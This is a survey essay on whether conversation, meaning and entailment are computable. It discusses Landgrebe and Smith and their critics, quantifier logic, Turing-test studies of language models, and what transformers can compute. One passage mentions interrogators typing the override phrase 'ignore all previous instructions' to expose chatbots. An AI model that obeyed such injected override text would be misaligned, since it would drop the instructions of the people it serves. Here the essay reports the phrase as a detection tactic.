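Their examples show how much the words leave out. "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall" could come from British tourists in France worried about when the war memorials close. It could also come from Oklahoma truck drivers going from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana, and worried about traffic. Conversations also change direction abruptly. Suppose Mary's seventh remark to Jack refers back to her third and reminds him of something in his past that she knows nothing about. If he answers with that in mind, his answer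 will make perfect sense to him but completely surprise her.

Landgrebe and Smith use such cases to identify three obstacles to modelling conversation. Every known type of mathematical model requires conditions that dialogue doesn't meet. Dialogue also varies so much that nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. And the examples would lack an essential part, because a recording captures what people said but not how they understood each other.

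On the first obstacle, they go through the models one by one. Differential equations work when a few variables are stably related, as in the spread of heat. The random-change model economists often apply to share prices requires each change to be independent of the past, have the same statistics at all times and follow a bell curve. Remarks in a conversation meet none of these conditions. Simpler chain models require the Markov property, meaning that the probability of the next step depends only on the present one, and Jack's answer violates it. Neural networks for sequences do well on road traffic and electricity use, which are repetitive. Programs that master Go by playing against themselves need an automatic score, and no one knows how to score a conversation that way. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test.

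The Markov property is a weaker obstacle than they suggest. Any process with a memory has the property if its whole history is counted as its present state, and language models do much the same when they predict the next word from the preceding text. Jack's private memory isn't in that text, but a machine in his place would need only a sensible reply, not necessarily the one Jack would have given.

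Landgrebe and Smith also compare an unexpected remark to radioactive decay, which is purely random. This comparison weakens their argument, and their own paper lists radioactive decay among the things that differential equations describe well. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but a program with the right half-life and a source of random numbers can produce a series of decays that looks just like a real one.

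The shortage of examples is more serious. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) makes a similar point about a machine that looks up its replies in a table. The other person might ask "Do you remember what my first question was?", so the table needs an entry for every possible history of the conversation, and it would not fit in the observable universe. This rules out storing every conversation, but a machine might still generalise from a sample, as children do after hearing a minute fraction of the conversations they could one day have. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that children also have bodies and wants of their own, and learn what people mean by living among them. The number of possible conversations doesn't settle whether a machine can learn enough from text to make up for the lack of such experience.

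### Complex systems

In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith extend the argument from dialogue to the brain. They divide systems into logic systems and complex systems. Logic systems, which include nearly everything engineers build, behave almost exactly as physics and logic predict. Complex systems have properties that prevent such prediction. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises the seven properties the book lists. They apply primarily to the brain, but most have a fairly obvious counterpart in conversation.

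| Property | Meaning | Counterpart in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change and evolution | The system gains and loses elements, and even kinds of element | New words, topics and aims come up as people talk |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different elements play different roles, and the roles can change | The same remark has different effects coming from a judge and from a friend |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | None, except through the speakers' bodies |
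| Non-ergodicity | Averages over many cases don't reveal the course of a single one | Each conversation depends on its own past |
| Drivenness | Outside energy keeps the system from settling down | Speakers keep forming new intentions |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between system and surroundings keeps shifting | A knock at the door becomes the topic |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start grow into large ones | One misheard word can start a quarrel |

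With the 2019 paper's claim about dialogue added as the first premise, the whole argument looks like this.

| | Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A machine with general intelligence would have to converse as freely as people do | The meaning of "general intelligence" |
| 2 | The only way to build one is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system | Available methods |
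| 3 | A computer can run only Turing-computable algorithms, which implement mathematical models | Computability in Turing's sense |
| 4 | To emulate a system, one needs a model that predicts its behaviour well enough | Prediction |
| 5 | The human brain and nervous system form a complex system | Physics and biology |
| 6 | Nobody can construct such a model of a complex system | Available methods |

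It follows that nobody can write the software, and so no machine will ever have general intelligence. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), makes the same core argument.

Only the third premise is about computability in Turing's sense, and supporters of the computability assumption accept it too. The rest of the argument is about what people can predict and which models they can build.

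### Unobtainable or uncomputable

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reply to the argument that, by the Deutsch-Wolfram hypothesis about physical systems, a computer could simulate a brain. They object that the hypothesis is a conjecture. They also say their claim is that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a complex system, not that its dynamics are "uncomputable once known". Obtaining these for a brain would mean specifying the state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings that constantly act on them.

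This does not count against the claim that conversation is computable, because a function can be computable even if nobody ever finds out which machine computes it. Landgrebe and Smith obscure the point a page later by writing that processes nobody can model mathematically "are not computable". By that standard, Turing's Manchester program would be uncomputable for everyone except Turing, even though it ran on a computer.

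Their main reason for thinking the models unobtainable is non-ergodicity. They illustrate it with a gamble, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The players' average money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses ends up losing about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everybody starts with $100, the average after a hundred rounds is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents. The average across players is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them.

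Landgrebe and Smith then argue that machine learning works only if the situations a program is later used in come from the same distribution as its training examples, and that with non-ergodic processes they don't. But non-ergodicity alone doesn't imply such a mismatch. The odds in the gamble never change, so a program that has learned them from one hundred rounds can simulate the next hundred. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, and in conversation the odds may change, as words acquire new meanings and new topics arise. They are right that a learning program then has no guarantee of success, but they go on to make the much stronger claim that success is impossible.

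### Rapaport and Simon

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, concentrates on the sixth premise. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he separates two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that no known mathematics can model a complex system, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion requires the second meaning, but the evidence in their book mostly supports the first. They give the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but they have no comparable proof. They argue against future mathematics partly by appealing to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

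He also argues that a machine doesn't need a perfect model. The book warns that a machine with an inadequate model might answer a cry for help with a routine question, or fail to understand a pun. People do both, especially under pressure. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection, and their definition of an adequate model supports them, because it allows errors that don't matter for the purpose at hand. But then the sixth premise depends on how accurate a model has to be for conversation. In 2019 they proposed that a person talking to the machine should not have to make any special effort because it is a machine. We can only find out whether a program meets that standard by testing it.

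Simon makes the most damaging objection, which concerns the second and fourth premises. No model can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but meteorologists can build models that produce realistic hurricanes, with the right sorts of winds and paths. Similarly, Simon argues, it may be possible to build something that talks as well as a person does even if it is impossible to predict what a particular person will say. In the 2024 paper, he compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which musicians used to make real music even though the machines could not reproduce the tiny irregularities of a human drummer's timing.

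Landgrebe and Smith can still claim that people somehow manage in a world full of complex systems, and that a machine would need adequate models of those systems to do the same. Simon argues that people don't have such models either. They can't tell whether it will rain in a month's time, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Conversation seems to be similar. Landgrebe and Smith themselves observe that a misunderstanding may go unnoticed throughout a dialogue. If speakers rely on rough guesses and correct some of their mistakes afterwards, then making rough guesses doesn't disqualify a machine.

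Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that some complex systems cannot be adequately modelled, though he mentions NASA's success in deflecting an asteroid as a sign of how far approximation can go. He also doubts that computers are always simple systems. A neural network in training can get stuck in a poor solution depending on the path it took, which is a form of non-ergodicity, and once trained it responds to context. Landgrebe and Smith answer that producing output like that of a complex system doesn't make something a complex system. That may be true, but the claim that a machine could compute a speaker's replies is only about the output.

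### ChatGPT and later models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the same year as the book. Landgrebe and Smith regard it as narrow AI with an unusually wide repertoire. They argue that it calculates the most probable string of symbols to follow a prompt, and has no knowledge of the world or of what its own answers mean. They compare the things it describes to things in a novel, which have only the properties the text gives them. They also hold that such programs can react to what a user types but can't sustain a conversation that satisfies a person's psychological needs.

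Most of this is about how the program works and whether it understands, and a program could produce excellent conversation by the method they describe. Landgrebe and Smith come closer to the question of performance in 2026 by examining the tests on which language models score well. In one widely used programming test, OpenAI checked 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't show that an ability is missing, but they predict that better tests, with fresh material, would show that models can't cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training data.

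By 2026, AI programs had produced original mathematical proofs, which count against that prediction because training data cannot contain a proof that nobody has found. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics resembles Go, because a proof checker can score every attempt automatically. This distinction is fair, so success in mathematics is only indirect evidence about conversation. But by making this reply, they would give up the general claim that programs fail whenever they meet something new.

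### Judging what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further than Landgrebe and Smith by arguing that cognition itself is not computational. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, with the possible inputs and moves laid out in advance. A living thing starts without one, so before it can apply any rule, it must pick out the few features of its surroundings that matter to it. They argue that no formal procedure can fully capture this ability. They attribute it to all organisms, even bacteria, and trace it to the way living things maintain themselves and so have something at stake.

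Conversation constantly depends on this ability. A listener who hears "It's cold in here" has to work out whether the speaker is talking about the window, the heating or their own mood. Fodor later had doubts about the computational theory of mind for a similar reason. Almost anything a person believes could bear on a question, and he saw no way for a computer to search all of those beliefs.

Rapaport and Simon were not replying to Jaeger and colleagues, but some of what they say applies here. Rapaport borrows from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith the point that every model must leave out most of the world to be useful, so computers can ignore things. Simon's remarks about rules of thumb suggest that people don't search everything they believe either. They check what usually matters and sometimes miss something relevant. It may well be impossible for a procedure to identify the relevant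 facts in every conceivable situation, but no organism can do that, so its impossibility would not show that what organisms actually do is uncomputable.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar has something at stake and a program may not. This could be a reason to deny that the program cares about anything, but by itself it is no reason to think that no Turing machine could compute which way the bacterium will swim. Jaeger and colleagues would also need to show that the organism's behaviour follows no computable law. The lack of a formal rule for relevance doesn't show this, for the same reason that Turing gave about rules of conduct.

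## Whether meaning and entailment can be computed

A listener must know what "It's cold in here" means before wondering whether it is a hint about the window. People who disagree about whether a machine can work out meanings often have different tasks in mind, such as translating a sentence into logical formulas, checking whether a formula is true in some situation, or deciding what follows from it.

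### From words to formulas

Moot and Retoré work through *Every kid watched a cartoon*, which leaves open whether all the kids watched the same cartoon. Each word has a category and a meaning. The categories resemble Bar-Hillel's, with S for a sentence, np for a noun phrase and n for a common noun. As before, A\B combines with an A on its left to make a B, while B/A does the same with an A on its right.

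| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| every | (S/(np\S))/n | λP λQ ∀x(P(x) → Q(x)) |
| kid | n | kid |
| watched | (np\S)/np | λy λx watched(x, y) |
| a | ((S/np)\S)/n | λP λQ ∃y(P(y) ∧ Q(y)) |
| cartoon | n | cartoon |

The symbol λ marks an input that a meaning still needs. *Every* takes two properties, P and Q, and gives the statement that everything with P also has Q. When *every* combines with *kid*, the property of being a kid replaces P.

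The reading with a single cartoon takes four steps.

1. Put a placeholder, y, where the object belongs. *Watched* combines with it to make an np\S.
2. *Every kid* is an S/(np\S), so it combines with the result to make a sentence, ∀x(kid(x) → watched(x, y)).
3. Take the placeholder out again. This leaves an S/np, a sentence that lacks a noun phrase at its right end, with the meaning λy ∀x(kid(x) → watched(x, y)).
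4. *A cartoon* is an (S/np)\S, so it combines with this to give ∃y(cartoon(y) ∧ ∀x(kid(x) → watched(x, y))).

To get the other reading, we use a placeholder for the subject as well and bring in *a cartoon* before *every kid*. This gives ∀x(kid(x) → ∃y(cartoon(y) ∧ watched(x, y))). The grammar allows no third reading.

A machine can do all this because only finitely many derivations differ in meaning, so the search is finite, as in Bar-Hillel's procedure. Filling in the inputs also ends, because each input accepts only one type of thing, such as an individual or a property. This rules out functions that apply to themselves, which can make a program run forever.

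The lexicon can also handle some shifts of word meaning. It can let *barked* apply to a sergeant but not to a table. It can allow *Washington borders the Potomac* and *Washington attacked Iraq* while blocking *Washington borders the Potomac and attacked Iraq*.

The computation needed to list a sentence's readings grows quickly with the number of quantifiers, because a sentence with n quantified noun phrases can have up to n! readings, or 3,628,800 when n is ten. Some sentences have fewer because not every order of the quantifiers makes sense. *Every representative of a company saw most samples* has five readings instead of six, because the sixth would put the company's variable outside the scope of its quantifier.

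Even finding one derivation is NP-complete in this kind of grammar. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of them, with no known polynomial method. The proof needs more deeply nested categories than linguists use, and if nesting is limited to a fixed depth, a derivation can be found in polynomial time. But this simple grammar misses some readings, and Moot and Retoré think that any grammar that gets them all right will be NP-complete at best. Filling in the inputs could in principle take far longer, because a meaning can copy its input over and over. They expect that no real word needs such repeated copying, and that a patient person could confirm this by checking fewer than 500 grammatical words.

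The formula does not determine which things are kids, since it contains the symbol "kid" just as the sentence contained the word. Richard Montague, the American logician who developed this method, identified a sentence's meaning with the set of possible worlds in which its formula is true. No machine could print out such a set, so Moot and Retoré stop at the formula. A critic using Montague's definition can say that meanings are uncomputable and still agree with Moot and Retoré about what a machine can do.

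### What follows from what

In *Semantic Complexity in Natural Language*, Pratt-Hartmann (2015) starts with the sentences of Aristotle's syllogisms and adds other English constructions. For each resulting fragment of English, he asks how hard it is to tell whether a set of sentences can all be true together. A method for this would also decide entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when they can't all be true while the conclusion is false.

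| Fragment | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Every*, *some* and *no* with *is a* | *Every artist is a beekeeper* | Very easy (memory grows only with the logarithm of the input) |
| The same with transitive verbs | *Some artist admires no beekeeper* | The same |
| Verbs with two objects as well | *No artist recommends every beekeeper to some carpenter* | Polynomial time |
| Syllogisms with relative clauses | *Every artist who is not a beekeeper is a carpenter* | NP-complete |
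| Transitive verbs and relative clauses | *Every artist who some beekeeper admires is a carpenter* | Exponential time |
| The same with pronouns | *Every artist who admires a beekeeper hates every carpenter who despises him* | Undecidable |

The last result assumes that a pronoun can refer to any noun phrase the grammar permits. If the pronoun had to refer to the nearest one, the problem would be decidable, but adding verbs with two objects would make it undecidable again.

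The proof uses a puzzle about colouring an infinite grid of points. The task is to determine whether the whole grid can be coloured with a given finite set of colours, under rules about which colours may appear to the right of each colour and which may appear above it. No Turing machine can do this for every set of rules. Pratt-Hartmann describes the grid in English with invented verbs. A point "aiches" the point to its right, "vees" the point above it and "dees" the point diagonally above it to the right, and "anti-vees" is the reverse of "vees". He writes, "Every vertex dees every vertex which anti-vees some vertex which it aiches", where *it* refers to the first vertex. This means that going right and then up always leads to the diagonal neighbour. A companion sentence ensures that going up and then right leads there too, and other sentences can state the colour rules. The sentences can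 all be true together only if the grid has a permitted colouring, so a machine that could always determine whether such sentences can all be true would solve the puzzle.

A machine can still list the entailments of this fragment, since the sentences all translate into first-order logic, but no machine can recognise every non-entailment. By the Church-Turing thesis, a person following a method has the same limit, and people don't seem to do better without a method. If some artist admires no beekeeper, and every beekeeper admires some artist, then some artist is not a beekeeper, though few people see this at once. (If the first artist is a beekeeper, he admires some artist, who can't be a beekeeper because the first artist admires none.) In his table, Pratt-Hartmann puts this argument in the same class as plain syllogisms, so he calls its extra difficulty purely psychological.

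People also make mistakes with much simpler arguments. In *Interpreting Quantifier Combinations*, Gierasimczuk and Szymanik (2008) asked students to judge four short inferences, including one from *Some tulvers are mells* to *Some mells are tulvers*. In Warsaw, 45 of 90 philosophy students got all four right, as did 28 of 32 computer science students at Stanford. Undecidable entailment therefore doesn't prevent a machine from reasoning as well as people do.

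### Hintikka's branching quantifiers

In 1973, four years before he argued from the word *any*, Hintikka claimed that the usual practice of writing quantifiers in a single line can't capture some English sentences. His best-known example is

*Some relative of each villager and some relative of each townsman hate each other.*

On his reading, the choice of a villager's relative depends only on the villager, and the choice of a townsman's relative depends only on the townsman. Logicians write this with two separate rows of quantifiers, ∀x∃y above ∀z∃w, and call them branching quantifiers. An equivalent formula uses functions:

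∃f∃g∀x∀z[villager(x) ∧ townsman(z) → relative(f(x), x) ∧ relative(g(z), z) ∧ hate(f(x), g(z))]

Here f picks a relative for each villager and g picks one for each townsman. In an ordinary formula beginning ∀x∃y∀z∃w, the choice of the townsman's relative can also depend on the villager.

A small example shows the difference. The first villager's relatives are Ada and Alf, and the second's are Bea and Bob. The first townsman's are Carl and Cora, and the second's are Dan and Dora. The pairs who hate each other are Ada and Cora, Ada and Dora, Alf and Carl, Bea and Carl, Bea and Dan, and Bob and Dora.

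Ada and Bea each hate somebody in each townsman's family, and Carl and Dora each hate somebody in each villager's family, so the ordinary reading is true whichever side we start from. Hintikka's reading is false. Ada would have to represent the first villager, because Alf hates neither Dan nor Dora. Cora and Dora would then have to represent the townsmen, but neither Bea nor Bob hates Cora.

First-order logic has axioms and rules that prove all its logical truths, so a machine can list them. Logic with branching quantifiers has no such system. To see why, consider a sentence, INF, which states that for some object c and some functions f and g,

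∀x∀z[(x = z ↔ f(x) = g(z)) ∧ f(x) ≠ c].

Letting x and z be the same object shows that f and g are the same function. The formula then means that f never gives two objects the same value and never gives c. Adding one to a whole number is such a function, with c = 0. No function from a finite collection to itself can meet both conditions, because if it never repeats a value, its values must include every member of the collection, including c. INF is therefore true only if there are infinitely many things.

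For any first-order sentence F, "INF or F" is a logical truth exactly when F is true in every finite universe. A machine that listed the logical truths of the new logic could therefore list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite universe. *The generalized quantifiers of natural language are predicatively definable* (Walsh 2026) cites a theorem of the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot that no machine can do this. For any Turing machine and input, there is a first-order sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt. This sentence is true in some finite universe exactly when the machine halts. Its negation is therefore true in every finite universe exactly when the machine never halts, and no machine can list all the cases that never halt.

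English has this problem even if Hintikka is wrong about the villagers. *Either there are infinitely many things, or F* is an English sentence, provided that *infinitely many* has its mathematical meaning. If English can also express all of first-order logic, no machine can list all the entailments of English, and no set of rules that people could check would prove them all.

### A bound on everyday language

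Entailment concerns every possible situation. For a single finite village and town, a machine can always determine whether Hintikka's sentence is true by trying every choice of relatives, though this may take a long time.

Mostowski and Szymanik (2012), in *Semantic bounds for everyday language*, propose a limit on how hard such checks can be. They define everyday language as the part of a natural language in which "logicians communicate with bakers", excluding technical talk. They argue that it contains only notions definable in existential second-order logic, whose formulas assert that certain sets, relations or functions exist and then describe them in first-order terms. The formula with f and g above is an example. Ronald Fagin proved in 1974 that such formulas can define exactly those properties of finite situations that are in NP.

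Mostowski and Szymanik's main argument concerns how people could find out that a sentence is true. *Most villagers and most townsmen hate each other* can mean that some majority of the villagers and some majority of the townsmen all hate one another. With 20 villagers, a direct search might have to try 167,960 groups of eleven villagers, and with 40, about 131 billion groups of twenty-one. But if somebody names the right groups, anyone can check them quickly. Mostowski and Szymanik call this indirect verification and think NP is exactly the class of problems that allow it.

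Mostowski and Szymanik also appeal to a test that the logician Jon Barwise proposed in 1979. *Everyone owns a car* can be denied with the simple sentence *Someone doesn't own a car*, but some sentences need the clumsy prefix *it is not the case that*. Barwise took an easy denial as a sign that a sentence is first-order. The theorem behind his test applies only if the sentence and its denial can both be expressed in existential second-order logic, so they treat the test's success as evidence for their thesis. This evidence is fairly weak, because the test's success rests on intuitions about a small number of sentences.

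If some problems in NP have complements outside NP, as most theorists expect, Mostowski and Szymanik's thesis implies that a sentence can be everyday while its denial is not, even if both use only ordinary words. They accept this awkward consequence. They also exclude *at most countably many* from everyday language. That seems reasonable, but without an independent test of what is everyday, one could dismiss any other counterexample in the same way.

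Walsh reaches a similar bound for single quantifiers from two properties that linguists have found in them. First, *Most students smoke* is equivalent to *Most students are students who smoke*. Second, adding irrelevant objects to the universe doesn't change whether the sentence is true. If these properties also hold in a wider class of models than linguists usually consider, then a sentence with such a quantifier has a certificate of its truth or falsity in any finite situation, which a machine can check in polynomial time. Anyone who counts branching quantifiers as typical of natural language would have to accept a weaker bound.

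Even if these bounds are correct, they don't make entailment decidable. Every first-order sentence falls within Mostowski and Szymanik's bound, and first-order entailment is undecidable.

### How people read and check quantifiers

Gierasimczuk and Szymanik also tested whether people read sentences as Hintikka did. Using nonsense nouns, they first asked the same students whether *More than 12 fleems and more than 13 coodles hate each other* implies the same sentence with the two noun phrases swapped. The Warsaw students answered 90% of the questions in this part as predicted and the Stanford students 93%, which suggests that people treat the two noun phrases alike.

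In the main test, each student judged nine sentences, such as *More than 1 square and more than 2 circles are connected by lines*, against pictures of squares and circles, some joined by lines. In seven pictures, the sentence was true when the two ordinary readings were combined, one starting from the squares and the other from the circles, but false on the branching reading. In the other two, it was false either way. The answers fitted the combined reading 93% of the time in Warsaw and 96% at Stanford, and 67 of the 90 Warsaw students and 28 of the 32 Stanford students chose it every time.

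Students who accepted those seven pictures were clearly not insisting on the branching reading, though Gierasimczuk and Szymanik acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that nobody ever uses it. The combined reading and a single ordinary reading are both true in these pictures, so the case against the single reading depends on the first test. The experiment's sentences also had two quantifiers, whereas Hintikka's has four.

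Other experiments measure how hard single quantifiers are to check. A machine that looks at dots one at a time needs two states to check that all are blue, and four to check that at least three are. Checking *most* requires comparing two numbers that have no upper limit, which a pushdown automaton can do but a finite automaton cannot.

Human performance follows the same division. In the brain-imaging study *The relative contributions of frontal and parietal cortex for generalized quantifier comprehension*, 17 participants judged three types of quantifier.

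| Type of quantifier | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 85.4% | 1,797 ms |
| Cardinal (a fixed number) | 95.6% | 1,261 ms |
| Logical | 97.2% | 1,293 ms |

The difference between the last two types was not statistically significant. These results may reveal something about how people check sentences, but they don't show that any quantifier is beyond a finite automaton in practice, because checking a display of limited size takes only a limited number of states.

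### Casares on Turing-complete language

Casares (2017), in *Universal Grammar is a universal grammar*, argues that the brain circuitry for language is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. One objection is that human grammars seem to be decidable. He answers that a language for writing programs can have a very simple grammar. In *Syntax Evolution* (2015), he points out that tables of rules for Turing machines form a regular language, so a finite automaton can check whether a table is well formed, but what the table will do is undecidable in general. Casares attributes this to "functional semantics", the rules for carrying out what an expression describes. He thinks English has such a semantics because readers can follow a manual for the programming language LISP written in English.

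Casares answers the objection correctly, but the claim about language is harder to establish. Anybody who can follow rules can do what a Turing machine does, given enough time and paper. That ability belongs to the reader, and translating an instruction into a formula doesn't require carrying it out. Casares also cites *This sentence is false*, which he says sends anyone looking for its meaning into an infinite loop. In practice people notice the problem and stop, and he admits that a language could contain such a sentence without being Turing-complete.

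His thesis also sets only a minimum for what speakers can do. They might be able to do everything a Turing machine can and more, so Lucas and Penrose could accept that people are Turing-complete.

### Understanding and the outside world

In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside pass in questions written in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching shapes and passes characters back. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer following the same rulebook as a program would also have only symbols and rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

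Many critics reply that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not understand a word. His critics can say that the memorised system would understand even if he didn't. Neither side has found an argument that convinces the other.

Searle's Chinese room story assumes that a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese exists and that a person can follow it mechanically. By the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine could then compute the answers. Searle argues that a machine giving the right answers would still lack understanding, so his argument can't show that the answers are uncomputable.

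Putnam's objection concerns how words refer to things. In a 1975 paper he imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth could have been in the same psychological state when they said "water", yet they would have been referring to different liquids. Putnam concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

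If so, no machine could work out what a speaker's words refer to from the state of the speaker's head alone, because that input is incomplete. What the words refer to may still be computable from an input that also includes the speaker's surroundings. Similarly, addition is computable, but the adding machine described earlier can't find a sum from only one of the two numbers.

*Is Semantics Possible?* (Putnam, 1970) comes closer to a claim about computability. Putnam argues that no list of familiar properties defines "lemon", because a green lemon is still a lemon and the usual yellow ones might turn out to be abnormal. He adds that knowing all of a thing's properties does not settle "in any mechanical or algorithmic way" whether it is a lemon. Even someone with a complete physical description of a fruit might not know that its chromosomes make it a lemon, and deciding this may require finding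 the best scientific theory. Putnam is probably right that the word's meaning provides no algorithm for finding that theory. He does not argue that no machine could find it or use it to identify lemons.

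## What language models show

For most of this dispute's history, no machine could talk well enough to test the claims made in it, but many language models now can. A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it produces language by predicting one token after another. Everything such a program does with language is Turing-computable. The open questions are how much of human language these programs cover and how a machine could learn the rest.

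### Prompts and seeds

At each step, the model's network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text is "It's cold in", the model might give "here" a probability of 0.6, "the" 0.3 and "Finland" 0.1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.6 selects "here", anything from 0.6 to 0.9 selects "the", and anything higher selects "Finland". The program adds the selected token to the text and repeats the process until it selects a token that marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit.

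The model computes the probabilities by ordinary arithmetic on numbers with a fixed number of digits. The draws usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, which expands a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, therefore define a model as a function g(x, s) = x ∘ r, where x is the prompt, s is the seed, r is the reply and ∘ joins two strings. They conclude that the whole system is a deterministic Turing machine. A person with enough paper and time could work out the same reply by hand. The length limit guarantees that the calculation ends. Without it, the model might never select the end marker for some prompt and seed, and g would be undefined for that input.

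In real systems, parallel processors may add rounded numbers in a different order on each run, so the same seed can give different replies unless the programmer fixes the order. A company could also take its random numbers from a physical source, but the probability of each reply would still be computable.

A language model is not a grammar, however, because it normally gives every token a probability above zero and so could produce any string, including "the the the". Its fluency shows that a machine can produce plenty of grammatical English, which Hintikka never denied, but not that a machine could list all the grammatical sentences and nothing else.

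Wan and Mei compare language models with an ideal predictor that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It takes into account every program that could have produced the text so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. No Turing machine can calculate the resulting probabilities exactly. Wan and Mei construct a computable sum from programs based on a language model. This sum can't exceed Solomonoff's, and it rises as the model's predictions improve, but that doesn't establish how close a trained model gets. Language isn't shown to be uncomputable just because the ideal predictor is, since that predictor has to work for every computable source of text, and English speakers may be much easier to predict.

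### Turing tests since 2025

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the strongest experiment so far. As in Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online service. Each played eight games of up to five minutes, four as interrogator. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

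They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o), Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In some games the prompt also gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
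| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Guessing would give 50%. In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check, and its low score shows that interrogators were not just guessing. But the score is also a reason to be cautious about the test, since a very simple program won almost a quarter of its games. In one of them, the interrogator chose ELIZA because the real person seemed too hostile to be human.

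*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of 30% of interrogators fooled for five minutes were a prediction about machines around the year 2000, though they are often quoted as the pass mark for his test. GPT-4.5 easily exceeded that prediction, but five minutes is a short test, and most interrogators spent it on small talk. The few who made a strange remark or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions" were the most accurate.

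Later experiments have been smaller. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, in a study that 36 people completed. Judges compared two written answers to each question instead of holding two ongoing conversations. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions in which everyone judged everyone else. The people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

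These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, which claimed that a program could converse only on narrow topics, and against the view that chatting with a stranger requires an uncomputable process. A lookup table could in principle handle any five-minute exchange. The experiment shows that a program small enough to build can do so too, and that engineers can find one by training on text.

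Tests of language models can't settle several of the arguments. Hintikka's argument concerned an infinite set of sentences, and Lucas's concerned what mathematicians could prove given unlimited time. Searle assumed that his Chinese room gives perfect answers, so better answers from a real machine can't refute him.

### What transformers can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, every layer updates the numbers that represent each token by combining information from other tokens, a process called attention. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer text increases the amount of parallel computation in each layer but not the number of successive steps before the next token.

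William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem in 2023. They showed that a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can do whatever a transformer can do in a single pass, provided the number of digits in the transformer's calculations grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Such a circuit is essentially a McCulloch-Pitts net without loops, whose number of neurons may grow polynomially with the length of the input.

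A finite automaton can track the order of five cups through any list of instructions such as "swap the first and third", because it needs only 120 states, one for each order. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no polynomial-size threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length, so no transformer can do it in one pass. Yet a transformer can check whether a string has as many a's as b's, which no finite automaton can do, because attention can average over the whole string. If the conjecture holds, then, transformers don't match any level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

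The model can track the cups easily if it writes down their order after each swap, because each new line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can recognise any regular language if it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input's length. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. In 2025 they showed that a transformer can also recognise every regular language without intermediate tokens if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

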